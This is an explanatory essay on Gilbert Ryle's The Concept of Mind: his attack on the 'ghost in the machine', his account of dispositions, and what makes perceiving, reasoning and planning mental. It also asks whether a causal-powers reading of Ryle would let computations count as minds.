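# Ryle on what makes a process mental, and what follows for machines

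## What was Ryle arguing against, and what did he put in its place?

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked a picture of the mind that he traced chiefly to René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher. Ryle argued that many of the words people use about minds describe what a person is able or inclined to do, whereas Descartes's followers took them to name hidden events. He wanted to explain how these words work, and did not claim to have discovered anything new about minds. He compared ordinary speakers to villagers who know their way around the parish but could not draw a map of it. They use words like "careful" and "witty" correctly every day, and go wrong only when they try to explain how such words work.

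On one interpretation of the book, a mental process is the kind of process it is, such as planning or perceiving, because of what it can cause. This thesis matters for machines because computations can cause things too. Interpreters disagree about whether Ryle held it, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what he rejected.

### The official doctrine

"Official doctrine" was Ryle's name for a theory he thought most philosophers, psychologists and religious teachers accepted with minor reservations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* divides the doctrine into claims about what exists, what people can know and what mental words mean.

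On the view Ryle was arguing against, a human being has a body and a mind, which are different kinds of thing. Only the body is in space and obeys the laws of mechanics, and anyone can inspect it. Each person therefore lives through two histories side by side, a public one of bodily events and a private one of mental events. The two affect each other, since the legs carry out what the mind decides and what reaches the ear has something to do with what the mind perceives, but how they do so is notoriously hard to explain. The interactions between the two histories belong to neither of them, so neither introspection nor a laboratory experiment could find them.

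According to the doctrine, a person knows her own mental events directly, through consciousness and introspection, a sort of inward looking, and in normal circumstances she cannot be mistaken about them. Defenders of the doctrine had already added "in normal circumstances" in response to Sigmund Freud's evidence of motives that people sincerely disown. She can only conjecture about anyone else's mind. She watches the other body and supposes, by analogy with herself, that similar behaviour comes from similar mental events.

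The claim about words follows from this. If a mind is a private history, verbs such as "know", "hope" and "intend" must name episodes in that history, or tendencies for such episodes to occur. On this view, someone who says that a neighbour is hoping for rain is reporting something only the neighbour could observe. Ryle aimed his main argument at this last claim.

Ryle nicknamed the doctrine "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine", and admitted that the nickname was deliberately abusive. He thought Descartes was restating older theological ideas about the soul in the new language of physics.

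### A second mechanism

In the book's opening chapter, *Descartes' Myth*, Ryle traces the doctrine to Descartes's response to Galileo, who had shown that a single mechanical theory could cover everything in space. Descartes accepted this as a scientist, but as a religious man he could not accept that human beings differ from clockwork only in complexity. He inferred that because words for intelligent conduct do not stand for mechanical processes, they must stand for non-mechanical ones. On this view, some movements of the tongue have mechanical causes, but intelligent ones must be caused by non-mechanical workings of the mind.

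Ryle argued against what he called the para-mechanical hypothesis, the view that hidden mental causes, working like a second mechanism, produce intelligent behaviour. He thought Descartes had kept too much of mechanics in his account of the mind. Descartes could describe the mind only by negatives (it is not in space, it does not move, nobody else can observe it), yet he still treated it as a thing with states and processes that acts on other things. Minds became, in Ryle's phrase, "just bits of not-clockwork". The problem of free will then returned within the mind, because a second mechanism would presumably run on rigid laws of its own.

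Anyone who reads Ryle as a causal theorist has to account for this passage, because he lists "cause" and "effect", along with "thing", "state" and "process", among the categories that Descartes applied to both bodies and minds.

### The category mistake

Ryle argued that the doctrine was one big category mistake. To make a category mistake is to treat a concept of one logical type as if it belonged to another. A concept's logical type is the set of ways it makes sense to use that concept.

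His best-known illustration is a foreigner on a first visit to Oxford. The visitor sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. Somebody has to explain that the university is the way these are organised, not another institution behind them. Once he has seen them and understood how they fit together, he has seen the university. Another of Ryle's examples shows why this kind of mistake makes ordinary things seem mysterious. A man can talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer when discussing public finance. But if he also thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will wonder why he never meets him in the street, and will end up imagining someone insubstantial, a sort of ghost.

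A rough test for the mistake is to join two terms with "and" or "or", which produces nonsense or a joke if the terms are of different types. A customer can buy a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not those two and a pair of gloves. Ryle thought that "there exist both bodies and minds" fails in the same way, even though each half is proper when said alone. He did not adopt materialism, the view that only physical things exist, because asking whether it is minds or bodies that really exist already puts them in the same category.

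None of these examples proves that "mind" is a word like "university". Someone could grant everything about Oxford and still believe that the mind is an extra thing. Ryle knew this. He used the examples to explain the charge, and set out to support it by showing that the official doctrine has absurd consequences. In the lecture notes *Ryle's behaviorist view of the mind*, Speaks (2006) takes the comparison to mean that the mind is a construction out of particular mental states, so that once somebody has explained the states, nothing is left to explain. On that reading, Ryle's main remaining task is to say what the states are.

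### The main objection

The absurd consequence that Ryle put first concerns everyday talk about other people. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that "believes", "intends" and the rest name episodes in a private history.
2. Only the person whose history it is can observe those episodes.
3. An onlooker who says "she intends to leave" can then never check the remark against what it is about. Nor can he lean on a known correlation between behaviour and episodes, because he has never observed the two together in anyone except himself.
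4. So no teacher, magistrate, biographer or friend could have any assurance that such remarks are true.
5. But people make these remarks all the time, generally get them right, and know how to correct them when they are wrong.
6. So the words do not name such episodes.

Ryle drew far-reaching consequences from the fourth step. People classed as insane might have inner lives as rational as anyone's and differ only in their behaviour, and nobody could tell. A man could not vouch for his own sanity either, since he could not compare his performances with other people's.

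Ryle then applied the argument to Descartes's original problem, which was how people differ from machines if the laws of mechanics don't distinguish them. He argued that the question could arise only because everyone could already tell intelligent behaviour from unintelligent behaviour. The criteria they used could not have come from hidden causes that nobody could observe. Descartes himself told good arithmetic from bad in the same way before and after he had his theory.

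Speaks distinguishes two ways of taking the objection. It may be the familiar sceptical worry that nobody can be certain about other minds, or the claim that, on the official doctrine, nobody could have any evidence about them at all. The second is far more damaging. Many philosophers accept that we lack certainty, but if we had no evidence, we couldn't explain why people correct one another's judgments of character and often end up agreeing. A dualist can reply that each person has at least one observed case to reason from, their own. Ryle answered that nothing could ever independently confirm an argument from that single case.

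According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle objected to the hiddenness of the supposed episodes, so his argument counts equally against theories on which mental words name brain events or computations, which are also hidden from most speakers. This extension looks less secure than the original argument. Ryle did not object to bacteriologists discovering causal connections between bacteria and diseases, and doctors could recognise many of those diseases before anyone had seen the bacteria. A mental word might likewise pick out an inner process by its outward signs, as long as somebody could in principle look inside and check. The objection is strongest against episodes that no second person could ever observe.

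### Dispositions and occurrences

Ryle's replacement depends on distinguishing dispositions from occurrences. An occurrence is something that happens at a time, such as saying a word or feeling a twinge. A disposition consists in what its bearer would do or undergo in given circumstances. To call glass brittle, for example, is to say that it would shatter if struck or strained, which can be true even if it never breaks.

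Ryle argued that many mental words work like "brittle", and that their grammar shows this. We can say that someone ran for two minutes, rested, and started running again, but we don't say that someone knew the date of a battle for two minutes and resumed knowing it after a rest. A man who is asleep can still know French, even though he isn't using it.

Brittleness shows itself in nearly the same way every time. Ryle called such dispositions single-track, and put a pipe-smoker's habit in the same class. He was most interested in dispositions whose exercises he called "indefinitely heterogeneous", which are usually labelled many-track. Even some physical properties are many-track. A hard object resists deformation, but it also makes a sharp sound when struck, and a ball bounces off it. Jane Austen needed a thousand situations to convey the particular pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*,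 because no single type of action could have shown it.

Ryle complained that philosophers expect a belief, such as the belief that the earth is round, to be exercised in one standard way. Since nobody ever catches the believer doing this, they suppose that he does it in private, silently reaffirming "the earth is round" with a feeling of confidence. Ryle replied that believers seldom do anything like that. Even if someone did, it would not show that he held the belief unless he also drew the appropriate inferences and imagined, said and did many other things that fit. If he did all those other things, it would not matter whether he ever recited the sentence to himself. Ryle also described a skater who keeps insisting that the ice will hold while he stays near the edge and calls his children back from the middle. The skater's conduct shows that he has doubts, whatever he tells other people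 or himself.

The mistake is easy to see outside philosophy. A solicitor drafts wills, defends clients and witnesses signatures. It would be silly to conclude that there must also be an activity of "solicitoring", and that, since nobody has ever seen it, solicitors must do it behind locked doors. Ryle thought that philosophers had invented private acts of knowing and believing in much this way. (He also had a separate argument that a prior act of planning cannot always be what makes an action intelligent, since the planning would need planning too.)

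Ryle held that the statement "John knows French" is an "inference ticket", a licence to move from some facts to others, rather than a report of an incident, hidden or otherwise. For example, it lets us infer from John's having read a telegram in French that he understood it. We don't withdraw the statement if he fails to answer while drunk or asleep, or if he can't follow a highly technical treatise. He only has to cope fairly well with most ordinary tasks. Other people can find out whether he does, so this account passes the test that the official doctrine failed. It leaves open whether a disposition, so understood, also causes the behaviour in which it shows itself, and Ryle's readers disagree about what he thought.

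### What Ryle did not deny

Ryle said several times that there is more to a mind than tendencies to visible behaviour. He wrote that doing long division is a mental process, and so is making a joke, but he denied that "there occur mental processes" means the same sort of thing as "there occur physical processes". He also warned against exaggerating the role of dispositions, since describing people also takes plenty of words for occurrences.

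Ryle accepted that much ordinary thinking is silent internal monologue, often accompanied by visual images, but he held that the silence is inessential. Children learn to talk aloud before they can talk to themselves silently, and a sum done on paper is as much a piece of thinking as one done in the head. He also held that people really do imagine tunes and sights, but that there is no inner object they hear or see when they do. A man who pictures his old nursery seems to see the nursery itself, though he is not actually seeing it or a private picture of it. Ryle treated dreams similarly, denying that the dreamer watches a private film.

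These admissions do not restore the official doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some episodes can be private without all of them being so, and that the main objection needs only many cases in which other people can tell what is going on in someone's mind. Sensations are a greater difficulty for Ryle. Speaks notes that the dispositions in the book include being prone to *feel* certain things, and that Ryle never explains what it is to feel a pain or an itch. Ryle ended his chapter on sensation by admitting that there was much more to say about sensation words and that he did not know what it was.

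How serious that gap is depends on what Ryle was trying to do. Logical behaviourism is the view that statements about minds can be translated into statements about actual and possible behaviour, with no mental words left over. On this view, "she is thirsty" means something like "she would drink if someone gave her water, and would look for a tap if nobody did", and so on. Ryle expected people to call his book behaviourist and thought the label harmless, and many readers, including Speaks, have taken him to be a logical behaviourist. If they are right, he needed an account of pain and never gave one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this reading, and the round-earth example is good evidence against it. Ryle's list of what would show that someone believes the earth is round has no end, and it includes inferring and imagining, which are mental terms themselves and which a person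 can do while sitting still. The list therefore can't be the complete translation into non-mental terms that logical behaviourists wanted.

### The causal thesis

The causal interpretation takes up Ryle's emphasis on what people can do and applies it to mental processes themselves. It relies on the notion of a causal power, which is a capacity to bring about certain effects in certain conditions. In plain words, the thesis is that what makes a mental process the kind it is, and distinguishes it from other kinds, is its causal powers, including its power to influence other mental processes. Philosophers call this a thesis about individuation. It combines three claims, and a person could accept some of them without the rest:

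- What a process does fixes which mental kind it belongs to. Planning is planning because of the job it does, whatever it consists of.
- The doing is causal. The process brings about effects, and would bring about others if conditions were different.
- The effects include effects on other mental processes. A plan changes what a person notices, and what she notices can lead her to revise the plan.

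Ryle never stated the thesis in these words, and his text supports some of its three claims better than others. He would have welcomed the emphasis on doing, although he usually spoke of what *people* do, while the thesis is about processes inside them. The causal claim is the most contentious, given what he said about Descartes and the categories of mechanics. The claim about other mental processes has some support in the round-earth example, since inferring and imagining are among the things a believer does. But Ryle treated them as exercises of the belief, and an exercise is not obviously an effect. Speaking French is an exercise of knowing French, and it sounds odd to say that the knowledge produces the speech as a stone produces a crack in a window.

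The thesis is closer to functionalism, a theory that became prominent after Ryle's book. Functionalism holds that a mental state is whatever state stands in certain causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Pain, for example, would be the state that injury typically causes and that typically causes wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop. Philosophers call such a pattern of causes and effects a causal role. Functionalists are often said to have kept Ryle's insight that minds and behaviour belong together and added the causes he had left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that putting the causes back revives the para-mechanical hypothesis, with physical machinery in place of the ghostly kind.

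The three claims do not mention brains or any other material. If they are true, a computation with the right powers would actually be planning, reasoning or perceiving. That conclusion depends on the claims themselves, and attributing it to Ryle would require showing that he thought of minds in causal terms at all.

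## What makes something an act of planning, reasoning or perceiving, according to Ryle?

A clown trips and tumbles much as a clumsy man does, except that he does it on purpose, after long rehearsal, and where the children can see him. The audience applauds his skill at looking clumsy. Ryle thought they were applauding the tumble itself, whereas a follower of the official doctrine would say they were applauding an unseen, clever performance in the clown's head that causes it. They admire the tumble as the exercise of a skill. A skill is a disposition rather than a public or private event, so it is neither visible nor hidden, just as a habit of talking loudly is neither loud nor quiet.

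Ryle used many such pairs. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises from which it follows, but nobody calls the parrot logical. A boy thinking about cricket may answer a multiplication problem by rote and give the same answer as a boy who works it out. The best-known pair comes from Ryle's later essays, and the anthropologist Geertz retells it in *Thick Description*. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One twitches involuntarily, while the other gives a friend a conspiratorial wink. The movements are identical, so a photograph couldn't show which boy was winking.

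Ryle agreed with his opponents that the movement alone does not settle the matter. They looked for a hidden event that accompanied one movement but not another that looked the same, while he looked at what else the person does and could do. Suppose a soldier hits the bull's eye. If he did it by skill, he can hit it or come close again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and after a miss his next shots will probably get closer and closer. He can also tell his neighbour how much to allow for the wind. None of these signs alone proves that he can shoot, but a modest number together usually leave no reasonable doubt.

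Ryle's drunken chess player fails similar tests. He makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan, but the spectators put it down to luck. Most of his other moves break the rules or have no tactical point. He would probably not repeat the move in the same position, or applaud it if someone else made it, and he can't describe the threat to his king. Other people can check these statements about what he could and would do.

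### Drill and training

Among the dispositions people acquire, Ryle distinguished habits, which people build up by drill, from intelligent capacities, which they build up by training. In drill, a recruit learns to slope arms (bring the rifle to the shoulder) by repeating the same motions until he can do them in his sleep. Reading maps, which a soldier is not expected to do automatically, requires training. Training also includes plenty of drill, but the instructor criticises the pupil and shows him examples so that he develops his own judgment.

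Intelligent practices also differ from habits in that each performance is modified by earlier ones instead of copying them. Most adults walk along a pavement without minding their steps, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and in a high wind tests his footholds and stays ready for emergencies. He tends not to repeat mistakes, and if a new trick works he keeps it and improves on it. Ryle described him as teaching himself how to walk in those conditions while he walks.

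A learner shows intelligence mainly by correcting errors and coping with cases he has not met before. He does not have to be able to state any rules. A boy can learn chess by watching others play and noticing which of his moves they accept. He knows the rules if he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent cheats. If he could recite the rules perfectly but couldn't make the moves, he would not know how to play.

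Ryle cared about the range of situations in which the learner could afterwards do something suitable, and did not treat the teaching method as decisive. He counted learning rhymes by heart as a primitive form of learning, because the child also becomes better able to learn other things by heart.

### Doing something with one's mind on it

A person can have a capacity and still use it carelessly. A good driver, for example, sometimes drives badly because he is not paying attention. Ryle used the term "heed concepts" for words about paying attention, such as "noticing", "taking care", "concentrating" and "trying". Some verbs, such as "plan" and "ponder", already imply heed. A man can mutter or fidget absent-mindedly, but it makes no sense to say that he is absent-mindedly planning or pondering.

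Ryle found two accounts of heed inadequate. According to one, driving carefully is driving plus a second activity, supervising the driving. But a driver can't stop driving and go on taking care, as a person who hums while walking can stop walking and go on humming. Supervising can also be done carefully or carelessly, so adding it doesn't explain care.

According to the other account, calling a driver careful only describes a tendency to cope if an emergency arises. Ryle thought this was partly right, because we find out whether someone attended to a chapter by questioning him soon afterwards, and if he can't give the gist we conclude that he didn't. But we can order someone to pay attention, whereas it would be odd to order him to be likely to do something. Reading attentively can also be more tiring than reading inattentively. So attending must be something that is going on at the time.

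Ryle's solution was to treat statements about heed as reporting both an event and a readiness. He called them "mongrel categoricals" because they are partly categorical, saying that something is so, and partly hypothetical, saying what would be so if something else were. His example was a migrating bird. Someone who says that a bird is migrating need report only one event, its flight south. But she is also explaining the flight and committing herself to claims about what the bird would do in other conditions, so she can be wrong in more ways than someone who says only that it is flying south.

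Similarly, the careful driver has not thought of a donkey bolting out of a side street, but he is ready for one, and his readiness already affects how he drives. When we say that he is taking care, we mean that he is doing what the road now requires in a frame of mind in which he would do something else if the road required it.

Birds, however, do not apply their minds to migrating, so Ryle needed a further difference. He compared a migrating bird with a soldier who fixes his bayonet when the sergeant orders it. Both descriptions are mongrel categoricals, but describing the soldier as obeying implies that he has learned some lessons and not forgotten them, whereas describing a bird as migrating does not imply that it ever learned to fly south. Ryle offered this difference as "at least a minimal part" of the answer. He added that the soldier fixes his bayonet *as* the thing ordered, and would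 have done something else if the order had been different.

The humming test is good evidence that care is not a second activity alongside driving, but much weaker evidence about inner processes in general. The test would give the same result if driving carefully depended on events in the driver's brain that can occur only while he is driving.

### Perceiving

Ryle called "look" and "run" task verbs, and "see" and "win" achievement verbs. An achievement verb applies only if some condition is met beyond the person's own efforts. A runner wins only if his rivals reach the tape after him, and a player in the parlour game hunt-the-thimble finds the thimble only if there is a thimble where he points.

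Ryle used grammar to support the distinction between task verbs and achievement verbs. People can look for a nest carefully or methodically, but they can't see it that way. He said that achievement verbs belong to the referee's vocabulary and task verbs to the player's. A player usually knows without investigation what he has been trying to do, but he may have to find out whether he succeeded. A proofreader who claims to have seen a misprint withdraws the claim if he learns that the word was correct.

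According to Ryle, nobody can see what is not there because we do not call an experience seeing unless the thing is there. Some philosophers had inferred instead that people must have a special faculty of perception that never goes wrong. Ryle replied that nobody can cure a patient who stays ill, either, because we do not call a treatment a cure unless it works, and we do not infer from this that doctors are sometimes infallible.

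Recognition requires both success and the use of something the perceiver has learned. Ryle explained this with the tune "Lillibullero". A listener who knows the tune hears the notes as he expected them, and is startled if the pianist goes wrong. He does not have to think of the name, remember earlier hearings or silently anticipate the next bar. A man hearing a waltz for the first time has only a rough idea, from other waltzes, of what to expect, so he has to puzzle out how this one goes. Ryle described the listening of someone who knows the tune as "specially schooled hearing", a single activity rather than hearing plus a fast piece of reasoning.

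He then applied the same account to sight. Someone who spots a thimble has learned how thimbles look in ordinary conditions, and is ready for how this one will look if he moves closer, even though he never thinks of moving closer. Ryle deliberately began with a tune, "Lillibullero", because hearing it takes time. A person can see a gatepost in an instant, which tempts theorists to imagine inferences too quick to notice.

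In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle still assumed that perceiving involves having sensations. He was unhappy with this assumption at the time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how he corrected it in a 1956 paper. Some feelings, such as pain and giddiness, are not ways of finding anything out, and nobody gets better at them with practice. Other feelings are discriminations, as when a racing driver feels the car going into a skid before an ordinary motorist would. Seeing a cat requires neither kind of feeling, since it need not hurt and the eye does not touch the cat.

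Philosophers who say that all perceiving involves sensations must therefore mean something else, and Ryle suspected that they wanted raw data from which a perceiver could infer that there is a cat. He denied that recognition has to be an inference. On the same page, a child sees a word, an adult sees a misprint and a person who can't read sees a black mark. The adult needed an education to see the misprint, but she may see it at once, without inferring it.

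A psychologist could object that she might be making inferences without noticing them. That is possible, and Ryle's argument doesn't rule out every process in the visual system that resembles inference. He left optics and neurophysiology to specialists. But his examples show that we can decide whether someone recognised a misprint without first deciding whether any such process took place.

### Reasoning

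Philosophers had often described inference as a mental step that takes a thinker from premises to a conclusion. Ryle made fun of this by asking how many such steps John Doe took before breakfast, whether he enjoyed them, and whether the breakfast bell ever stopped him halfway between the premises and the conclusion. John Doe can easily answer other questions about his morning, but he would not know how to begin answering these.

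According to Ryle, "conclude" and "deduce" are achievement verbs like "arrive", and "infer" does not name a step. A journey to London may be long or short, but arriving there is not a process, so it is neither slow nor quick. Similarly, it would be absurd to say "I began to deduce, but had no time to finish". Some theorists noticed this absurdity and decided that inferring must be instantaneous. Ryle disagreed, because that still treats inferring as a process.

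According to Ryle, someone who draws a conclusion says something of the form "this, so that", whether aloud, on paper or silently, and knows that he is entitled to say it. To know this, he must be able to use the argument again in different words, and to use other arguments of the same family. He should also be able to recognise the argument's force when somebody else makes it. A true idea that happens to pop into his head after he hears the premises does not qualify, for the same reason that the parrot's remark about Socrates does not.

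Ryle's example of a good reasoner is a man arguing in court. He has to meet new objections and interpret new evidence, so he is probably constructing much of his argument for the first time. He watches for ambiguity and avoids inferences that an opponent could easily refute. He observes the rules of logic, but he doesn't recite Aristotle's formulae to himself or to the judge.

Ryle accepted that people sometimes discover a conclusion at a definite moment. On Wednesday afternoon, for example, a detective may say to himself for the first time that the poacher is innocent, so the gamekeeper must have killed the squire. He draws the same conclusion again when he explains the case to his superior, and again in court, but he doesn't make the discovery again. There may not even have been a first moment, because he may have gone over the clues for days while the loopholes gradually shrank until none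 were left.

Ryle thought the theory of inner steps came from confusing a finished argument with the work of producing it. "Premise", "conclusion" and "judgment" are useful words for the parts of the finished argument. Philosophers found these parts in books and supposed that the author had performed matching mental acts, in the same order, while working. Ryle compared thinking something out to making a path, which a farmer does by digging and rolling gravel. Once the path exists, the farmer can stroll along it. A printed proof corresponds to the stroll. Euclid's *Elements*, for example, doesn't record how Euclid found his theorems.

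The evidence from grammar is persuasive that "conclude" does not name a process, but it leaves open what process leads people to their conclusions. Winning a race takes no time either, but runners still have to run. Ryle accepted that people do plenty beforehand, including calculating, sketching diagrams and arguing with themselves, but he denied that this activity has to consist of steps matching the finished argument. In very familiar cases there may be no work left to do. Someone who hears that today is Christmas Day can say at once that tomorrow is Boxing Day, because years of practice have already made the argument obvious.

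### Planning

"Planning" is a task verb, so planning can be slow, careless or unfinished. Having a plan is different, and Ryle compared it to having a pen, which puts a person in a position to write but is not writing. Someone who has a plan is prepared to state it or carry it out if the occasion arises, and making a plan is the work of getting prepared.

Ryle discussed plans together with theories, and he used "theory" broadly enough to include a housewife's conclusion about whether a carpet will fit a floor. She spends the morning with a tape measure, pencil and paper. Afterwards she can tell her husband which way round the carpet will go, and she can lay it that way. Her words and her actions both show what she found out. Ryle complained that philosophers treated the ability to state the result as the main thing she gained, when it is only one of them.

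Ryle explains the work of thinking in terms of rehearsal. A thinker says something tentatively. If it seems promising, he repeats it to get used to the idea and see whether he can work with it. If it turns out badly, he gradually gives it up. He also instructs and rebukes himself, and asks himself awkward questions so that he won't shirk the difficult parts. Most of this helps him reach the finished plan but does not appear in it.

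For Ryle, planning doesn't have to happen in words or in the head. An architect can think out a plan while moving toy bricks about, and a sculptor can plan a marble statue by modelling a piece of plasticine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which takes these examples from Ryle's later work, adds that putting such plans into words might take extra effort.

Being ready for something does not show that a person planned for it, as in the example of the driver and the donkey. A good plan also does not guarantee a good performance, since people can plan shrewdly and then act stupidly. Planning therefore differs from seeing, because a careful plan that fails is still a plan, whereas someone who looks carefully at an empty branch has not seen a bird.

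### Rodin's Thinker

Most of Ryle's examples in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) were of people whom others could watch at work. Rodin's statue *Le Penseur* (The Thinker) shows a man thinking silently, only sitting on a rock with his chin in his hand. *Ryle Remembered*, a London Review of Books review of Ryle's posthumous collection *On Thinking*, reports that he felt he had left this sort of reflection unsolved in the 1949 book. He started serious work on it in 1950 and was still working on it twenty years later, according to *A Peg for Some Thoughts*, a chapter in a volume on his philosophy.

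In his later essays, Ryle distinguished thin from thick descriptions of what someone is doing. On the thinnest description, the winking boy is contracting an eyelid. On a thicker one, he is signalling to a friend. Both describe the same action, but the thicker description includes more about it. Ryle's other example was a statesman who signs a peace treaty. He ends a war by writing the seven letters of his surname, and this too is a single action.

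Suppose The Thinker is murmuring geometrical phrases to himself. This is only a thin description, because a man could murmur the same phrases while reciting a lesson or talking in a fever. On a thicker description, he is trying them out to see whether they will lead him to a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises Ryle's use of the adverb "experimentally" here. His view counts as an adverbial account of thinking because the adverb describes how, and for what purpose, The Thinker is murmuring, not a second process alongside the murmuring. Explaining the adverb takes whole clauses, such as "in order to find out what happens when". Ryle argued that neither behaviourists nor Cartesians could account for the adverb, because behaviourists left out the purpose and Cartesians turned the purpose into an extra inner act.

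Ryle ranked such activities by sophistication. Following a guide is the simplest, guiding others along a known route is more sophisticated, and exploring is more sophisticated still, because an explorer tries a track without knowing whether it leads anywhere. The Thinker is exploring. For a mathematician, looking for a proof is more sophisticated than teaching it later, and teaching it is more sophisticated than her students' attempts to master it.

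Ryle did not think planning, reasoning and perceiving had a common ingredient. He thought that asking what thinking consists of was like asking what working consists of. Some thinking does not aim at a truth. Mozart's thinking produced something to play, and Cézanne could make mistakes in a painting without holding a false belief.

The adverbial account explains well how pondering differs from reciting the same words. It helps less when no words or images are passing through the person's mind, since it is then unclear what he is doing experimentally. Ryle suggested that some thinking should count as a sophisticated kind of *not* acting, which is hard to assess without more detail. His explanation also relies on an intention to find something out, which is a mental notion. This is no objection to Ryle, who was not trying to translate mental words into non-mental ones, but the account doesn't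 explain what it is about The Thinker that gives him that intention. In some cases, too, only the thinker can say what he is pondering, so other people have fewer of the checks that worked for the marksman.

### The criteria for the three verbs

Ryle's examples suggest roughly the following conditions for any candidate, human or not:

- To perceive a thing, it must have learned how such things look or sound, and must be using what it learned, so that it is ready for what comes next. The thing must also be there.
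- To reason, it must draw a conclusion knowing that the premises entitle it to do so. It shows this by reusing the argument in other words, by handling related arguments about new material and by avoiding fallacies.
- To plan, it must try out possibilities in order to find one that will serve, and come to be prepared to act on the result.

Many of these conditions concern performance over a range of cases. The performance is usually outward, because other people can check it, but silent reasoning counts as much as spoken reasoning. The learning requirement concerns the candidate's past. Ryle states it explicitly for perceiving, and if his comparison of the soldier and the bird is right, it extends to everything done with heed, including reasoning and planning. The requirement of success in the world applies most clearly to perceiving, but it also applies to some verbs of reasoning. For example,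 someone has proved a theorem only if the theorem is true and follows from the premises.

It is unclear how strictly Ryle requires learning. A man might wake from an accident able to shoot like an expert, though he had never had a lesson or practised. He would pass all the tests Ryle set for the marksman. But he would have learned nothing, so by the standard that separated the soldier from the bird, he would not be applying his mind when he fired. Ryle usually judged people by what they could do, which favours counting the man as skilled, but he also made past learning part of what it means to recognise or heed something.

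The requirement of success poses a clearer difficulty for the thesis that a mental process is the kind it is because of its causal powers. Suppose two people are in exactly the same internal state, but one is facing a thimble and the other a perfect illusion of one. Only the first sees a thimble, yet someone who knew everything going on inside each of them at that moment, and everything it could cause, could not tell which was which. A defender could reply that the thimble helped to cause what is happening in the first person. That is true, but it is a fact about where the process came from, not what it has the power to do. The defender would have to add history and surroundings to the thesis, or apply it to looking rather than seeing.

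## Did Ryle think that mental dispositions are causes?

Ryle took up this question in his chapter on emotion, and on the face of it he answered no. In his example, a man boasts on meeting a stranger, and somebody explains that he did so because he was vain. Ryle's opponents reasoned that vanity is a disposition, not an event, so it can't have caused the boasting. The cause had to be an event just before the man spoke, which they took to be a felt impulse of vanity. Ryle agreed that a disposition cannot be a cause, but he denied that people who explain an action by its motive are naming a cause.

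### Two meanings of "because"

Ryle compared two answers to the question of why a pane of glass broke. The first, that a stone hit it, reports the event that caused the breaking. The second, that the glass was brittle, states a general conditional: if anything struck or twisted the glass sharply, it would fly into pieces rather than stretch, dissolve or evaporate. This conditional does not report a further event. The stone's impact fits its "if" part, and the breaking fits its "then" part. Ryle said that the brittleness gives the reason the glass broke when struck, and he reserved the word "cause" for events like the impact.

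Ryle classed explanation by motive with explanation by brittleness. On his account, "he boasted from vanity" means that the man boasted on meeting the stranger, and that this fits a general truth about him: whenever he sees a chance of winning admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. Ryle thought "believe" belonged to roughly the same family as motive words, so the account extends to beliefs.

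Ryle gave several arguments against the supposed impulse. If vain people regularly felt a special pang of vanity, they would be the first to find out that they were vain, but they are usually the last. A man interested in symbolic logic may work at it all afternoon. Even if he felt a twinge of interest every twenty minutes, he would still be working from interest between the twinges, so working from interest can't consist in having them. Also, no one could check a claim about another person's twinges. Even if the boaster reported feeling an itch just before he spoke, many other things were happening at the same moment, and any of them might have been the cause.

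People do find out one another's motives, however. Ryle imagined a man who gives up a well-paid post for a humble government job, either from patriotism or to escape military service. To tell which, his acquaintances can look at whether he has been timid on other occasions, or indifferent to money, rather than ask him which pangs he felt while deciding.

These arguments work well against feelings as causes, but they are much weaker against a cause that nobody feels, such as a lasting brain state, which could be present between the twinges as well as during them.

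Ryle thought that actions have causes, but he denied that dispositions such as vanity, politeness and belief are among them. The brittleness of a glass does not explain why it broke at ten o'clock, and a man's politeness does not explain why he passed the salt to this neighbour at this moment. He passed it then because he heard his neighbour ask, or noticed his neighbour's eye wandering over the table. Ryle added that the happenings that get people to act are familiar and usually public. But "hear" and "notice" are mental verbs, so he let at least some mental occurrences count as causes of action.

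### Inference tickets and rails

Some philosophers objected to talk of dispositions by asking what "brittle" reports about a pane of glass sitting undisturbed in its frame, if it does not report an event. They said that a thing either has an attribute or lacks it, and that sugar in a dry bowl cannot hold solubility in reserve. Ryle thought this was a fair objection to anyone who takes "soluble" to report an extra, hidden fact about the sugar. He answered that true statements are used for many purposes, and reporting facts of that kind is only one of them.

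Ryle explained what disposition statements do by comparing them to scientific laws. Someone who knows how a pendulum's length affects its swing can measure two pendulums and infer how much slower the longer one will go, though the law mentions neither of them. Ryle compared the law to a season ticket, which entitles the holder to travel from one fact to another as often as needed. "John knows French" is a similar ticket, but it is about one particular person, and people use it to explain and influence what he does as well as to make inferences about him.

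Ryle anticipated the objection that inferences need something hidden to support them, as trains need rails. On this view, nobody could safely infer from John's knowing French that he will understand a telegram in French unless some hidden state in him connected the two facts. Ryle replied that people often know that a wire conducts electricity, or that someone knows French, without having discovered any hidden process. The only theoretical use of discovering one would be to justify predictions they already make. The theorist also has to infer the hidden process from the success of those predictions. If every inference needed a hidden process to support it, this one would need another, and so on without end.

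The regress is a good argument against a philosopher who postulates a hidden state to justify the inference. It does not work against a materials scientist who wants to know why one pane breaks and another bends, because she can examine the panes and find a difference. Ryle also seems wrong to say that her discovery would only entitle us to predictions we already make. If she knows the glass's structure, she may be able to predict how a new heat treatment will affect its brittleness, which nobody could learn from a record of past breakages.

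Ryle's denial that dispositions are causes is milder than it first sounds. He says in the same pages that when bacteriologists discover causal connections, they are just establishing laws, which give them inference tickets. Disposition statements are inference tickets too. So although brittleness is not among the causes of the breaking, to call the glass brittle is to say what an impact would cause it to do.

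### The logical behaviourist reading

Readers who take Ryle for a logical behaviourist give the strictest reading of his denial that mental dispositions are causes. They think that to attribute a mental disposition to someone is only to say what that person would do under certain conditions, so the disposition is not a further thing that could cause anything.

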